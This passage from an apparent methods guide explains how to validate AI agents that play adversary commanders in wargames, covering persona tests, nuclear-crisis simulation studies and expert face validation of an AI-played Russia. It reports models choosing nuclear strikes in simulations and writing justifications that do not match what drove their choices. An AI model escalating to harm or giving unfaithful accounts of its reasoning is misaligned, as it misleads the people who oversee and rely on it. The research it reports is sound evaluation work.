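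The other explanation is that the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had no second round. Its six actors made three choices each, which accounts for the 18 decisions missing from the second round. Gemini matched the students on 34 of its 63 first-round decisions. If those 34 included all 18 wildfire decisions, Gemini matched only 16 of the other 45, or 36%, and its agreement barely fell in the second round. The missing exercise can't explain the whole drop for every model, because on the same assumption Mistral's agreement would still have fallen from 27% to 16%.

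The scores also can't be compared with how often two groups of students would agree, because only one group played each actor. Gemini's first-round score would be about as good as another group's if two groups agreed on 55% of decisions, but poor if they agreed on 85%.

Solopova and colleagues measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of players. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The six models scored 0.41, or 0.39 with the students included.

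That small drop understates how much the students differed from the models, because only 6 of the 21 pairs of players include the students. If alpha is treated roughly as an average over pairs, agreement between the students and the models was about 0.34. The models agreed with each other somewhat more than with the students, so several models choosing the same order is weak evidence that a person would choose it.

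### What students can stand for

Students may decide differently from officers. *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006) gave both groups the same counterterrorism problem. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended doing something. The officers were also more willing to accept a good enough option, while the students searched harder for the best one. An agent that matched these students' decisions would have been too passive to represent the officers.

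Some evidence also favours the students. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, summarise Kertzer's review of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The review compared how much each group's answers changed when researchers changed something in the question. Only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between the groups.

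The two findings are compatible. Students might press on less often when the defenders are stronger, just as officers would, but still press on at a different rate from officers. Students' choices can help check whether an agent reacts to a change in the right direction, but they can't show how often officers would choose each option. They are even less useful as a standard for an adversary. Some students in the Arctic exercise played Russia, but matching them has the same weakness as matching an American Red team.

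### Why later turns need their own test

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) offer better-controlled evidence in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that first-round results can make a model look better than it is. They compared 120 pairs of models whose weights are public. One model in each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text. The other was the same model after the further training that chatbots normally receive, which teaches them to give answers people approve of. Both predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation.

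In the first round of bargaining, the further-trained model predicted people better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and worse in 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal. Shapira and colleagues argue that training for approval draws a model towards what people think they should do. That helps it predict a single decision, but people with a history with an opponent also bluff and retaliate. Instructions to play a selfish or emotional person didn't remove the base models' advantage.

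These were simple games about money or points, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a war. But a commander in a wargame also has a history with the opponent. Blue may have broken a ceasefire twice before Red reaches the river, for example. A checker who tests the agent only on scenarios with no earlier turns could miss its worst errors. The forty officers should face some decisions from late in a game, with the same account of earlier turns that the agent receives.

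### Whether detailed personas help

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* tests whether a detailed persona makes a model's answers more like people's. It repeats three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. In the first, participants choose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. In the second, they judge whether a military incident was deliberate, and the description varies in whether anyone died. The third attributes the same proposal to different authors. The human results came from 760 people who answered alone and 771 groups. The main model was GPT-4o, so current models might do better.

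Each persona combined a real person's survey answers about their background, politics and personality with a short written summary. The paper first compared how widely the model's answers and people's answers were spread. In the epidemic experiment, using personas reduced the gap between the two spreads from 0.274 to 0.037. The gap fell from 0.086 to 0.020 for the military incident and hardly changed for the proposal.

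A model's answers can vary as much as people's without matching them. The paper also used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. Personas reduced this distance from 0.256 to 0.102 for the epidemic, but raised it from 0.078 to 0.178 for the incident and from 0.249 to 0.291 for the proposal. At the river, an agent's orders could vary as much as those of Blue's officers, but be split between shifting and withdrawing when the officers were split between pausing and pressing on.

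Personas did better on treatment effects, which are the changes in people's answers when the experimenter changes one fact. The model matched the human result in all three experiments with personas, including one in which the change had no significant effect, and in two without them. The evidence for personas is weaker than this suggests, because the persona format was chosen after several were tried on the same three experiments. When the model was given survey answers without the written summary, it matched only one result.

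The simulated groups, which all used personas, moved in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Four still matched when the paper also considered statistical significance. One mismatch came from the wording of the scenario. Human groups of equals were more likely to see the incident as deliberate if people had died, but the simulated groups showed no clear effect. In the transcripts, the agents kept repeating the phrase "without further information" and recommended caution. A checker who finds a similar gap between the agent and Blue's officers should look for a phrase like this in the briefing.

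A staff that can find only ten officers may gain little by adding model runs to their answers. In a similar test in the paper, combining simulated answers with a quarter of the human data gave an average error of 0.085 in the estimated effects, compared with 0.086 from the human data alone.

### Matching an average and matching one person

The paper also checked whether the model could predict which kinds of people would react most to a change. The model and the human data agreed in 91 of 108 comparisons, and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference between kinds of people. The model reproduced none of the six differences in the human data and produced eleven that the humans didn't show.

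As with the investment proposals, errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. Suppose one Blue colonel presses on nine times in ten and another pauses nine times in ten. An agent that presses on half the time and pauses half the time, whichever colonel it is playing, matches the pair's average exactly but misrepresents both colonels.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found this problem on a large scale. They went back to the people in *Twin-2K-500* and compared them with their AI copies on 164 new outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale. The copies scored 0.748, but the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. With only fourteen basic facts about each person, such as age, education and political party, the model scored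 0.746.

Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the copies' answers and those of their originals, which shows whether the copies differ from one another in the way the people do. It averaged about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. With the basic facts alone it was 0.145, so the long questionnaires added only a little about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that low average error on personality questionnaires was not evidence that a model represented a particular person, because many models stayed close to what people in general would answer.

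Blue can test whether profiles make agents decide like particular people before anyone relies on an agent that plays a named Red general. The checker writes profiles of ten Blue officers, gives the officers and the agents using those profiles the same twenty decisions, and compares each agent's choices with those of its own officer and the other nine. If the agents match their own officers on 46% of decisions and the others on 45%, the profiles have captured almost nothing about the individuals. A Red general's profile will rest on less evidence than the Blue officers' profiles.

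At the river decision, the agent playing Blue paused in 80% of its runs, compared with 50% of Blue's officers. Playing Red, it paused in 70% of its runs, compared with 25% of Red's past cases. Together, the two comparisons show that the agent is too ready to wait for artillery under both profiles, even though they describe different armies, so the caution may come from the underlying model.

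## Finding out what produced the decision

The agent's excessive readiness to wait for artillery could come from the adversary profile, the way the game is built, or tendencies the underlying model shows in any role. A checker can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the decision. A sensible first test is to remove the profile. The next tests can substitute another adversary's profile, use a different model, reword the prompt, and change the stated objective.

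Each version needs many runs because a model often changes its answer when nothing else has changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, asking every version of each question five times. On questions about escalation in a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Anyone who ran such a prompt once with a profile and once without it could easily attribute a chance difference to the profile.

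### Removing the profile

In a profile removal test, the checker reruns a decision without the adversary profile to see whether the choice changes. The model's behavior without the profile is called the model default. At the river, the agent with Red's profile paused in 14 of 20 runs, pressed on in 3 and shifted in 3. Without the profile, it paused in 15, pressed on in 2 and shifted in 3. The results were nearly the same, so the profile's instruction to preserve the corps is probably not what makes the agent cautious. With only 20 runs of each version, however, the true difference in how often the agent pauses could be as large as 20 or 30 percentage points. Two hundred runs of each would narrow the margin to about nine points either side of the measured difference.

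The checker has to decide what counts as the profile. *ANIMASK*, which applied this test to characters in stories, removed personality, relationships and goals but kept the character's name, location and factual memories. In the river example, the checker would remove Red's doctrine and the commander's temperament but keep the commander's rank, the situation report, the earlier turns and the order to cross by nightfall. If the checker also removed the order, the agent would lose its objective as well as its character, and nobody could tell which loss had changed the decision. When Red is a real country, the name needs a separate test, because it brings in what the model has read about that country.

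*ANIMASK* stopped 40 stories, half of them English short stories and half Chinese drama scripts, somewhat past the middle and had six models play the characters from there. The replays produced 3,846 decision points. At each one, a judge model rated the character's action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by force, threat or deception. It also rated the action that the model playing the character took without the persona. Finally, with the character's real action hidden, the judge read the persona and the situation and named the step or steps that the persona called for.

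This gives a two-by-two table. The percentages below are ranges across the six models. They cover the 2,824 decision points of characters who still answered as their personas should when interviewed during the story.

| | Removing the persona leaves the choice the same | Removing the persona changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The action fits the persona | 64–76% | 7–18% |
| The action does not fit the persona | 6–11% | 6–9% |

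The top left cell is the most likely to mislead a checker, because the character's behavior fits its persona but the model would have done the same without one. A checker who asked only whether actions fitted the persona would have scored these models at 80 to 86%, although removing the persona changed fewer than one in five of the fitting actions.

The model's default choice already fit the persona at about three decision points in four. It was more cautious than the persona called for at about one in six, and less cautious at one in ten. The personas were least effective at producing extreme behaviour. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when it called for pressing, holding or yielding.

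The models also tended to leave things undecided. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. Pausing at a river is a similar choice because it puts off the commitment.

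The percentages don't transfer to a wargame because the test used fictional characters, not commanders. The test also removed each character's persona but kept the story the character had already played with it. Any influence the persona had already had on events therefore remained, so the test probably understates the effect of personas. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) avoids this problem in a ten-round nuclear game by fixing the first nine rounds in advance and asking the model to decide only the tenth. A checker can do the same for the decision at the river by giving every version of the agent the same prewritten account of the earlier turns.

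The two left-hand cells require different fixes. If Red's profile calls for waiting, the pause fits it and the profile adds nothing. That profile is probably wrong about Red and needs rewriting, because Red's commanders pressed on in seven of their twelve wartime crossings. If the profile calls for an assault, it may already be right, and the model is not following it.

### Swapping in another adversary's profile

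The removal test can't show whether the model ignores every profile or only this one. To find out, the checker keeps the river, the losses and the orders the same and gives the agent the profile of a different adversary, ideally one whose commanders nearly always attack from the march. If the agent then presses on in 15 of 20 runs, it can follow a profile, and Red's is too weak or too vague. If it still pauses in 14 of the 20, rewriting Red's profile is unlikely to help.

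Swapping the persona strongly affects some models' decisions. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) had seven agents play a spine surgery department and discuss 20 published cases. Between runs of a case, they changed only the instructions to the chair, who made the decision, and to the chair's deputy. A chair with no persona chose to operate at once in 57% of runs, an autocratic one in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. Surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of decisions under every persona, so the swap mostly changed when the surgeons would operate. A commander's profile might likewise change the hour of a crossing, which Blue's staff wants to know, without changing whether Red crosses.

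Part of the effect came from how Bai and colleagues wrote the personas, which gave rules of conduct such as ruling quickly and dismissing objections. When the instructions described only personality traits, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant one 76%. Traits alone also did not make the autocratic chair ignore more warning signs or drop the backup plan, both of which break good medical practice. If commanders work the same way, the word "bold" in a profile might bring an assault forward but not make the commander attack without a reserve. A specific rule, such as "Attacks without waiting for the heavy guns when ordered to cross the same day", should work better. As with doctrine, though, an agent that obeys such a rule mainly shows that it can follow instructions.

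Strong personas can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Three runs of the same medical case agreed 50% of the time without a persona, 85% with the autocratic persona and 90% with the avoidant one. But a chair that gives the same ruling in nearly every case will also tend to repeat it when a case is rerun. Bai and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 81% agreement with the autocratic persona and 86% with the avoidant one.

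A state's name alone can change a model's decisions, even without any profile. Jensen and colleagues placed different nuclear-armed states in otherwise identical crises. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or strikes made up 31% of the answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because states really do have different nuclear policies. In a small sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Swapping names can show that the name affects the choice, but judging whether that effect is correct requires evidence about the real state.

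Location seems to matter less. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran it 90 times with three models that are now old. Region had no significant effect on how often the agents struck civilian targets. Some regional differences appeared for targets with both civilian and military uses, which Gemini 2.5 struck 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With ten runs for each model in each region, the study could have missed smaller effects. Model choice mattered more. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per game, and LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47.

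### Swapping the model

If a different model makes a different choice with the same profile and in the same situation, the model is part of the cause. Payne ran 21 nuclear crisis games, 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the same two leaders. The profile of one leader, Premier Beta, describes him as unpredictable. Across all the games, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. Payne also reports that each model kept its characteristic style whichever leader it played. This is only a loose swap test, because changing leaders also changed the model's forces and whether it was the aggressor.

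The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose, in 6.9% of choices, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions.

This looks like the opposite of the caution in *ANIMASK*, though the two results are partly compatible. The story characters mostly waited, which is different from giving way, and GPT-5.2 also held back in games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them. When it played against itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude, however, escalated steadily to threatening cities. A checker therefore can't assume that language models are cautious or aggressive, and has to measure how the particular model behaves by default in the particular game.

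If a second model makes the same choice, the first model's own bias may still have produced it. In *ANIMASK*, all six models' stories differed from the authors' versions in the same direction, with less resolution and less intensity, so models from different companies can share a tendency. Suppose another model also pauses at the river in 14 of 20 runs. Pausing might be the right response to the river, or both models might be too cautious. Comparing them with the forty Blue officers helps separate these explanations, because only half of the officers paused.

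### Rewording the prompt

The checker can reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the decision changes, it depended on wording that should have been irrelevant. For example, the menu at the river includes "pause for artillery", and an agent whose profile mentions artillery in every paragraph may pick that option simply because the words match. The checker can relabel the option "hold on the near bank for two hours while the guns fire" and see whether the agent still picks it.

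The profile can be rewritten too. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) changed a persona's preference for "conversation and discussion" to one for "collaborative epistemic exchange". The new wording was meant to describe the same disposition without pointing directly to the available action of talking. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the persona effects that carried over from one setting to another came from words that named actions. A commander's profile that works only when its wording matches the menu of actions is unlikely to work in a game with free-text orders.

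The order of the options can also affect the decision, so it is worth checking. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run. Order made little difference to the answers about escalation, but when Llama 4 had to choose between cooperating on arms control and refusing, it picked the option listed second 65% of the time.

Even the language of the prompt can affect the decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* kept the crisis fixed and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This is a problem for anyone building a foreign commander, whose documents may exist in two languages, because a test in English doesn't validate an agent that will play in Russian.

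### Changing the objective

The goals and deadlines in a scenario can change a model's behaviour more than its character sketch does. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude won all six against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to a level between threatening the enemy's cities and issuing a final warning before all-out war. Someone who had seen only the games without a deadline would have described GPT-5.2 as restrained.

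The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios. In one, intelligence reports indicate that the enemy is about to launch a massive nuclear strike and the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". In another, defeat means the end of the regime. Escalation also won territory, so concessions tended to lose it, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the software's accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice.

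*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a known ending more cleanly. Four models played 320 games under four sets of rules. In the basic game, 65% ended in war. When the agents could communicate, 42.5% did. When they knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war. That is roughly what game theory would predict, because a known last round removes the reason to protect a relationship. The river example has a deadline too, so the checker should change "by nightfall" to "by tomorrow night" and see what happens.

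In League and Dawson's earlier runs, the players set their own agendas. Red resorted to nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave it an explicit objective. Based on a few runs, they suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer training data as a plausible explanation for escalation, but do not test it. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training data. The public record used to train a model would therefore contain many arguments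 for escalating and few for stopping.

Payne suggests another cause for GPT-5.2's behaviour. Training on human approval may have taught the model restraint, which lasted until a deadline meant it would lose by holding back. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as suggesting that this training produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite.

Neither the objectives nor the training data alone can explain all of the escalation. League and Dawson's players avoided war until their objective changed, though their training stayed the same. But when Jensen and colleagues asked eight models identical questions about escalation, the share of nuclear choices ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The two causes could also work together, if an order to win prompts escalatory reasoning that a model learned in training. The escalation also has limits. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence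 think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most often led to stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these explanations. Using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, it tests all four combinations of whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether the game gives them a goal or they set their own. If goals given by the game cause the escalation, it should appear in both versions where the game gives the goal and in neither of the others. If menus cause it, it should appear in both versions with a menu. If escalation is about equal in all four, the model's disposition or some other feature of the scenario is the more likely cause. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs of each combination, a gap of 20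 percentage points between two escalation rates would be hard to attribute to chance.

That experiment would not test the training-data explanation, because all four versions use the same training. Researchers could test it by taking a model whose weights are public, training one copy further on accounts of negotiated endings and another on the same amount of unrelated text, and running both copies through all four combinations. If the first copy escalated much less than the second, that would support Panda and Reddie's explanation.

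At the river, the checker can change the order from "cross by nightfall" to "cross by nightfall whatever the losses". Suppose the agent then presses on in 13 of 20 runs instead of 3. That one phrase would have affected the agent's decision more than the whole adversary profile, and whoever wrote the scenario would largely be deciding how Red behaves. The checker should then ask which of the two orders Red's army headquarters would give.

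### Why the agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

Reading the agent's explanation would be much quicker, but it wouldn't show whether the order depended on the stated reason. In most of its pauses, the agent at the river writes that it is waiting because the lead brigade has lost 30% of its vehicles. A real general might give the same reason, but a language model can write a sensible reason for almost any order.

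In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) directly altered a model's internal activity to make it more altruistic or more forgiving, then had it play standard games from game theory. Because they had introduced this influence themselves, they could compare it with the model's explanations. The changes shifted both its choices and its written justifications, but the two sometimes did not match. For example, a model might talk more generously without giving more.

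Payne's models wrote their assessments before they decided, and some of the results suggest that this reasoning mattered. Claude, for instance, wrote about a limit on how far it would escalate and then kept to it. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its position was collapsing and still continued the restraint that was causing the collapse. The models also had to explain, in the same response as each action, how the action fitted their forecast, and a model that has to give a justification will give one whether or not it had a reason for what it did.

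Interviewing the agent about its character doesn't help much either. In *ANIMASK*, the correlation between how well a character described its own traits and how often its persona changed its choices ranged from −0.22 to +0.09 across models. One character said in every interview that her supremacy came before any moral restraint, but then backed away from a forceful action just as the model did without her persona.

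A better test is to change the fact the agent cites. The checker reduces the brigade's losses from 30% to 5%, leaves everything else alone and runs the decision another twenty times. If the pauses fall from 14 to 4, the losses were a real cause. If they fall only to 12, the agent would mostly have paused anyway, whatever reason it gave. The checker should also change facts the agent never mentions, such as the hours of daylight left, because one of them may matter more.

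Some decisions do not depend on any facts. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened in the game. Such a player could give a different reason for invading in each game, and changing the facts behind those reasons would not stop the invasion.

The test can miss a cause when an agent has more than one sufficient reason for a decision. If the model's habitual caution is enough to produce a pause, removing the losses changes nothing, even though heavy losses might stop a bolder commander. The checker can repeat the test with the attack-minded profile from the swap. If that agent presses on when losses are 5% but pauses when they are 30%, losses do affect the model's decisions, and its caution hid the effect in the first test.

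In a system like Payne's, the checker can also test whether the agent's written reasoning guided its decision. The software stores the assessment the agent wrote before deciding, so the checker can replace it with one from a run in which the agent pressed on. If the agent still pauses, the assessment probably did not guide the decision.

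## Having experts judge the decisions

Rerunning the decision can show what makes the agent pause, but not whether a Red commander would pause. Red's manuals and past crossings help answer that, though games often reach situations that neither covers. The checker can then ask people who have studied Red for years. Suppose six specialists on Red read the agent's order to pause at the river, and five call it plausible. They are right, because Red's commanders paused in three of their twelve wartime crossings, or 25%. But the agent pauses in 70% of its runs, and the specialists' answers don't show that this is too often.

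### Why expert opinion is the usual check

Face validation means asking experts whether a model's behaviour looks reasonable. The experts compare a simulation with "their estimation of the real world", according to a US Army pamphlet quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *face validation* (2019). The standard is therefore the experts' own judgement, which nobody else can inspect.

According to Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, face validation has long been the most common way to check models of human behaviour. Typically, an expert gives a simulated force orders or changes its situation, watches what it does and decides whether that is realistic enough.

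The method works on any model, because every model takes in a situation and produces behaviour that someone can watch. Goerger thought that little more was possible for neural networks, whose inner workings were too complex to examine, and today's language models are far larger neural networks. Öztürk's *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects* explains that modellers also prefer face validation when they have little data and know little about the real system, as is the case with most adversaries. Sponsors often leave validation until the end of a project and pay for it with whatever money remains, which limits the number of experts and the number of runs they see.

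Experts may not notice when a model is wrong. Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues (2002), in *Validation of Human Behavior Representations*, call it a myth that experts will recognise invalid behaviour when they see it. Experts had often praised as distinctly "human" odd behaviour in a simulated force that a programming error had caused.

Harmon and colleagues also warn that experts can disagree about whether a model is valid. This was a problem for ModSAF, an American battlefield simulation, before a large exercise in 1997. Nobody had specified what its simulated forces needed to do, so reviewers compared them with reality and could always find something missing. Goerger reports that validation specialists at a 2002 workshop similarly warned that experts lose sight of what a model is for. A planning staff that has written down how it intends to use an agent should therefore give the experts that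 statement before they see any of the agent's orders.

Campbell and Bolton (2005) write in *Validating Human Behavior Representations* that psychologists generally regard face validity as the weakest form of validity. One reason is that people who have formed an opinion tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Campbell and Bolton still recommend asking experts, mainly because experts can point to specific faults, but they conclude that expert judgement alone can't establish that a model is valid.

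### How 182 officers rated the same soldiers

Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, measured how reliable expert reviewers are. They recruited 182 lieutenants and captains from the US Army's course for infantry captains, all with experience of urban warfare. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a copy of an Army training village with 28 buildings.

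Each officer answered 159 questions on worksheets adapted from the ones the Army uses to evaluate real squads. The questions ranged from small subtasks to overall performance. Some officers marked each item pass or fail, while others used a five-point or seven-point scale. The researchers also told some officers that the soldiers' actions came from a live exercise and others that they came from a simulation.

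The researchers looked for four biases.

| Bias | What counted as showing it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Giving no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | Repeating an early verdict of pass or fail in more than 90% of later answers, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | Giving overall grades out of line with one's own grades for the parts | 55 (30%) |
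| Contrast | Becoming much harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

Ninety-seven officers (53%) showed at least one of the four biases. One of these officers was harsher than the researchers' answer key on 20% of the first 45 questions and on 57% of the other 114. Telling officers that they were watching real soldiers did not significantly change how many showed a bias.

Some of these officers may have judged sensibly. One answered only 16 questions, apparently because the simulation gave too little information to answer the rest, and "can't tell" is sometimes the correct answer. An overall grade can also reasonably differ from the average of its parts. For example, a squad that fires on its own side should fail even if it does everything else well. Goerger and colleagues suggest letting experts give the parts different weights, which would show whether that explains the difference.

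The rating scale greatly affected the scores. On the pass/fail scale, 25 officers rated the individual soldiers' performance at 0.92 on average, where 1 is the best possible score. Another 24 officers, who believed the same thing about what they were watching, rated the same soldiers on one of the graded scales and averaged 0.48. Their instructions defined anything below 0.5 as failing.

The difference in scales explains only part of the gap. A pass/fail scale counts a lukewarm yes as a full 1, but if 92% of the officers using the graded scale had given even the lowest passing mark, about 0.67, their average would have been at least 0.61.

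Goerger and colleagues then removed the 97 officers who had shown a bias. The average over all groups rose from 0.68 to 0.80, but the gap between these two groups hardly changed, with averages of 1.00 and 0.54. The second figure is rough because it comes from only seven officers. Still, screening out biased experts without changing the scale may not fix much.

These officers knew the drills they were judging well and had an official worksheet. Specialists who are asked what a foreign general would do at a river have neither advantage, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely.

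### An AI-played Russia in the Arctic

The Arctic game that Wolfe describes shows what experts can find in an AI-played adversary. The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran the game in November 2025 and published its report in June 2026. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Fifteen officers from twelve countries played the NATO side and had thirty minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority.

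ChatGPT made Russia's decisions over five turns. Its instructions gave each Russian institution a weight, and Putin's government had the largest. They also included a penalty for actions that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home. Events could change the weights slightly; for example, the defence ministry's rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. Afterwards, the officers and four outside specialists on Russia assessed how plausible ChatGPT's behaviour had been.

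The officers found much of the AI's play realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI-played Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression and began deniable underwater operations. The officers recognised Russia's practice of combining several kinds of pressure while staying below the level that would unite NATO against it. The response also divided the officers, some of whom wanted to keep pushing while others urged restraint. An opponent that can do this is already useful for training.

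The simplest errors were factual. The AI offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that SOLAS does not provide for such zones. A gamemaster gave the AI's orders only a light review for obvious errors. Checking the trade figures and the treaty would have caught both errors before the players saw them, and is the same kind of check as looking up Red's stock of shells.

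However, the safety zone may not have been a mistake about how Russia behaves, since governments do misuse treaties deliberately. Wolfe also praises the AI for inventing a legal framework that had no real basis but was awkward to rebut in public, apparently the same claim. A checker could ask the same model, outside the game, whether SOLAS provides for safety zones. If it answers yes, the order probably rested on a false belief, but if it answers no, the claim could have been a bluff of the kind Russia might try.

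The specialists on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, although one specialist said Russia often approaches escalation as a repeated game of chicken. A backtest on Russia's past crises would have caught this by showing how often Russia makes such threats. It would also have checked the specialists' judgment, since people remember a few dramatic episodes more easily than many quiet ones.

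Wolfe suggests that the AI was cautious because its instructions penalised escalation and because language models tend towards measured, consensus answers. Rerunning the same turns without the penalty would help separate these causes.

Personal signalling was also missing, including direct messages between heads of state and the provocations that the specialists associate with Putin. The instructions gave Putin's government the largest weight but did not describe how Putin makes decisions or how much risk he accepts. Marking each sentence as about doctrine, an institution or an individual would have shown that almost none were about individuals. Comparing the profile's institutions with those that shape Russian policy would also have shown that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was missing.

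In every turn, the AI produced a neat package of coordinated actions that ran smoothly, while real Russian operations suffer from supply problems, poor communication, corruption and false reports to superiors. Checking whether Russia had the means to carry out each order would have caught some of this, but only if the organisers had first limited Russia's ships and crews. The profile would also need to state that subordinates' reports are unreliable, because a leader who knows this may plan differently.

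Some players felt the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. Rerunning one turn after a friendlier or more hostile NATO move would have tested this. The likely cause is that a change of 0.1 in one weight was too small to alter the decision.

Some of the AI's actions had no clear purpose. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any Russian goal. Its instructions listed priorities but no specific outcome for Russia to pursue in this crisis. Adding such an outcome and rerunning the turn would show whether the AI still proposed the conference.

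The specialists also wanted fuller reasons for each decision, and Wolfe recommends having the AI record which alternatives it rejected and why. Such a record would help reviewers find weak points, but the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its choice. The NATO players should not see the record. Wolfe reports that the game was less realistic for them because they could not read Russia's intentions, but real governments face the same difficulty.

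### Weaknesses of the Arctic review

No human team played Russia, so we don't know how the specialists would have judged one. They might have called American officers playing Russia too logical as well. *U.S.-China Wargame Pitting Humans Against Generative AI Capabilities* (National Security Institute, 2023) describes an earlier game in which the same institute tested human players and a language model side by side, so it could have done the same with Russia.

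The reviewers also knew they were judging an AI. People who expect a machine to be coldly rational may notice every sign of cold rationality and overlook other behavior. The NATO officers had the added difficulty of judging an opponent they had just played. Some remarked on the pressure its fast replies created, but that speed comes from the software and is not evidence that the AI behaved like Russia.

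Wolfe states that the specialists agreed on some points and had widely different concerns on others, but gives no ratings or counts, so readers can't tell whether one specialist or all four made a particular criticism. The game also ran only once, and another run might have included the nuclear threat that the specialists found missing. The model, listed in the report as "ChatGPT 4.0", was already old in November 2025, and a current one might do better or fail differently.

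The report is also inconsistent about how much time the game covered. The five turns together represent roughly 24 hours in the main text, but each turn represents about 24 hours in an appendix. The length of a turn affects how plausible a decision is, so if the reviewers assumed different lengths, they were judging different decisions. For example, coordinating an oil export ban, a UN protest and staged footage would be impressive within five hours but much less so within a day.

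### How to run a better review

The checks on facts and doctrine should come before expert review, so that experts don't have to search for broken rules and can concentrate on the questions that need judgement. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that a game played entirely by AI had "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". A reviewer absorbed in the story could miss such failures.

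The experts should then see AI and human decisions mixed together, without labels and one at a time. For the river, the checker could collect ten orders from the agent and ten from Blue officers playing Red, all responding to the same situation report. An editor would put every order into the same format and remove the stated reasons. The experts shouldn't learn the outcome of any order, because a lucky success can make a poor decision look typical of a skilled enemy.

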